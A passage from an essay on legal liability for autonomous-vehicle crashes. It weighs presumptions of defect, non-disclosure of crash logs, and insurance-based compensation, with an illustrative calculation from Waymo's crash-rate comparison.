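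Germany gets some of the same benefit from an older rule. The keeper of a car is liable for injuries caused by its operation, without proof of fault, and must carry insurance. New Zealand goes furthest. Its public scheme compensates people for almost every kind of accidental injury and largely bars them from suing for damages.

### Would manufacturers become insurers of every crash?

Manufacturers object that shifting the burden would make them pay for every crash, including those their cars could not have avoided. This worry has long been taken seriously in law. Ervin noted that someone hurt by a perfectly made axe has no claim against its maker, because otherwise the maker would be an insurer. Porter called the malfunction theory "already plenty potent" when he declined to extend it.

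The objection is convincing against a rule that presumes a defect after every collision. In the invented example, such a rule would attribute 110 collisions with running children to a defect, though a defect caused only ten. Companies with sound policies would have to rebut 90 false accusations, and would lose some of those cases because simulation rarely gives certainty.

This objection is much less convincing against a presumption that depends on an obvious malfunction or a failure to disclose. A company can avoid a presumption based on non-disclosure by handing over its evidence. In a case like the fire engine, the company holds the log, the weights and the simulator, and has probably already replayed the crash to improve its software. It can therefore explain the result much more easily than an outsider could discover it.

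A company with a pure end-to-end network may sincerely be unable to explain what happened, and would then lose some cases that a company with readable intermediate outputs could win. That seems fair, because the company put a system on the road that its own engineers can't interpret. The risk of losing would also give companies a reason to record more.

Paying ordinary compensation for every crash might not ruin a company. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance and their insurers pay for half of them, or 500. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars would be involved in 82 percent fewer crashes over the same distance, or 180. If Waymo paid for all 180, whoever was to blame, its average payment would have to be nearly three times as large as the insurers' before it paid more in total. A company whose cars crashed more often would pay more, but that is a weak objection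 to the rule.

This calculation leaves out punitive damages and verdicts on the scale of Hetsler's, which manufacturers have most reason to fear. A sensible compromise would be to pay ordinary compensation through insurance without proof of a defect, and to keep punitive damages for cases where the claimant proves one.

One drawback of insurance is that paying a claim doesn't reveal why the car crashed. A British insurer that hopes to recover its money from the manufacturer has a reason to find out. A company that builds the software, owns the fleet and insures itself lacks that reason, because it has nobody to recover from. If it pays each victim promptly, outsiders might never replay the crash unless a regulator demands the data.
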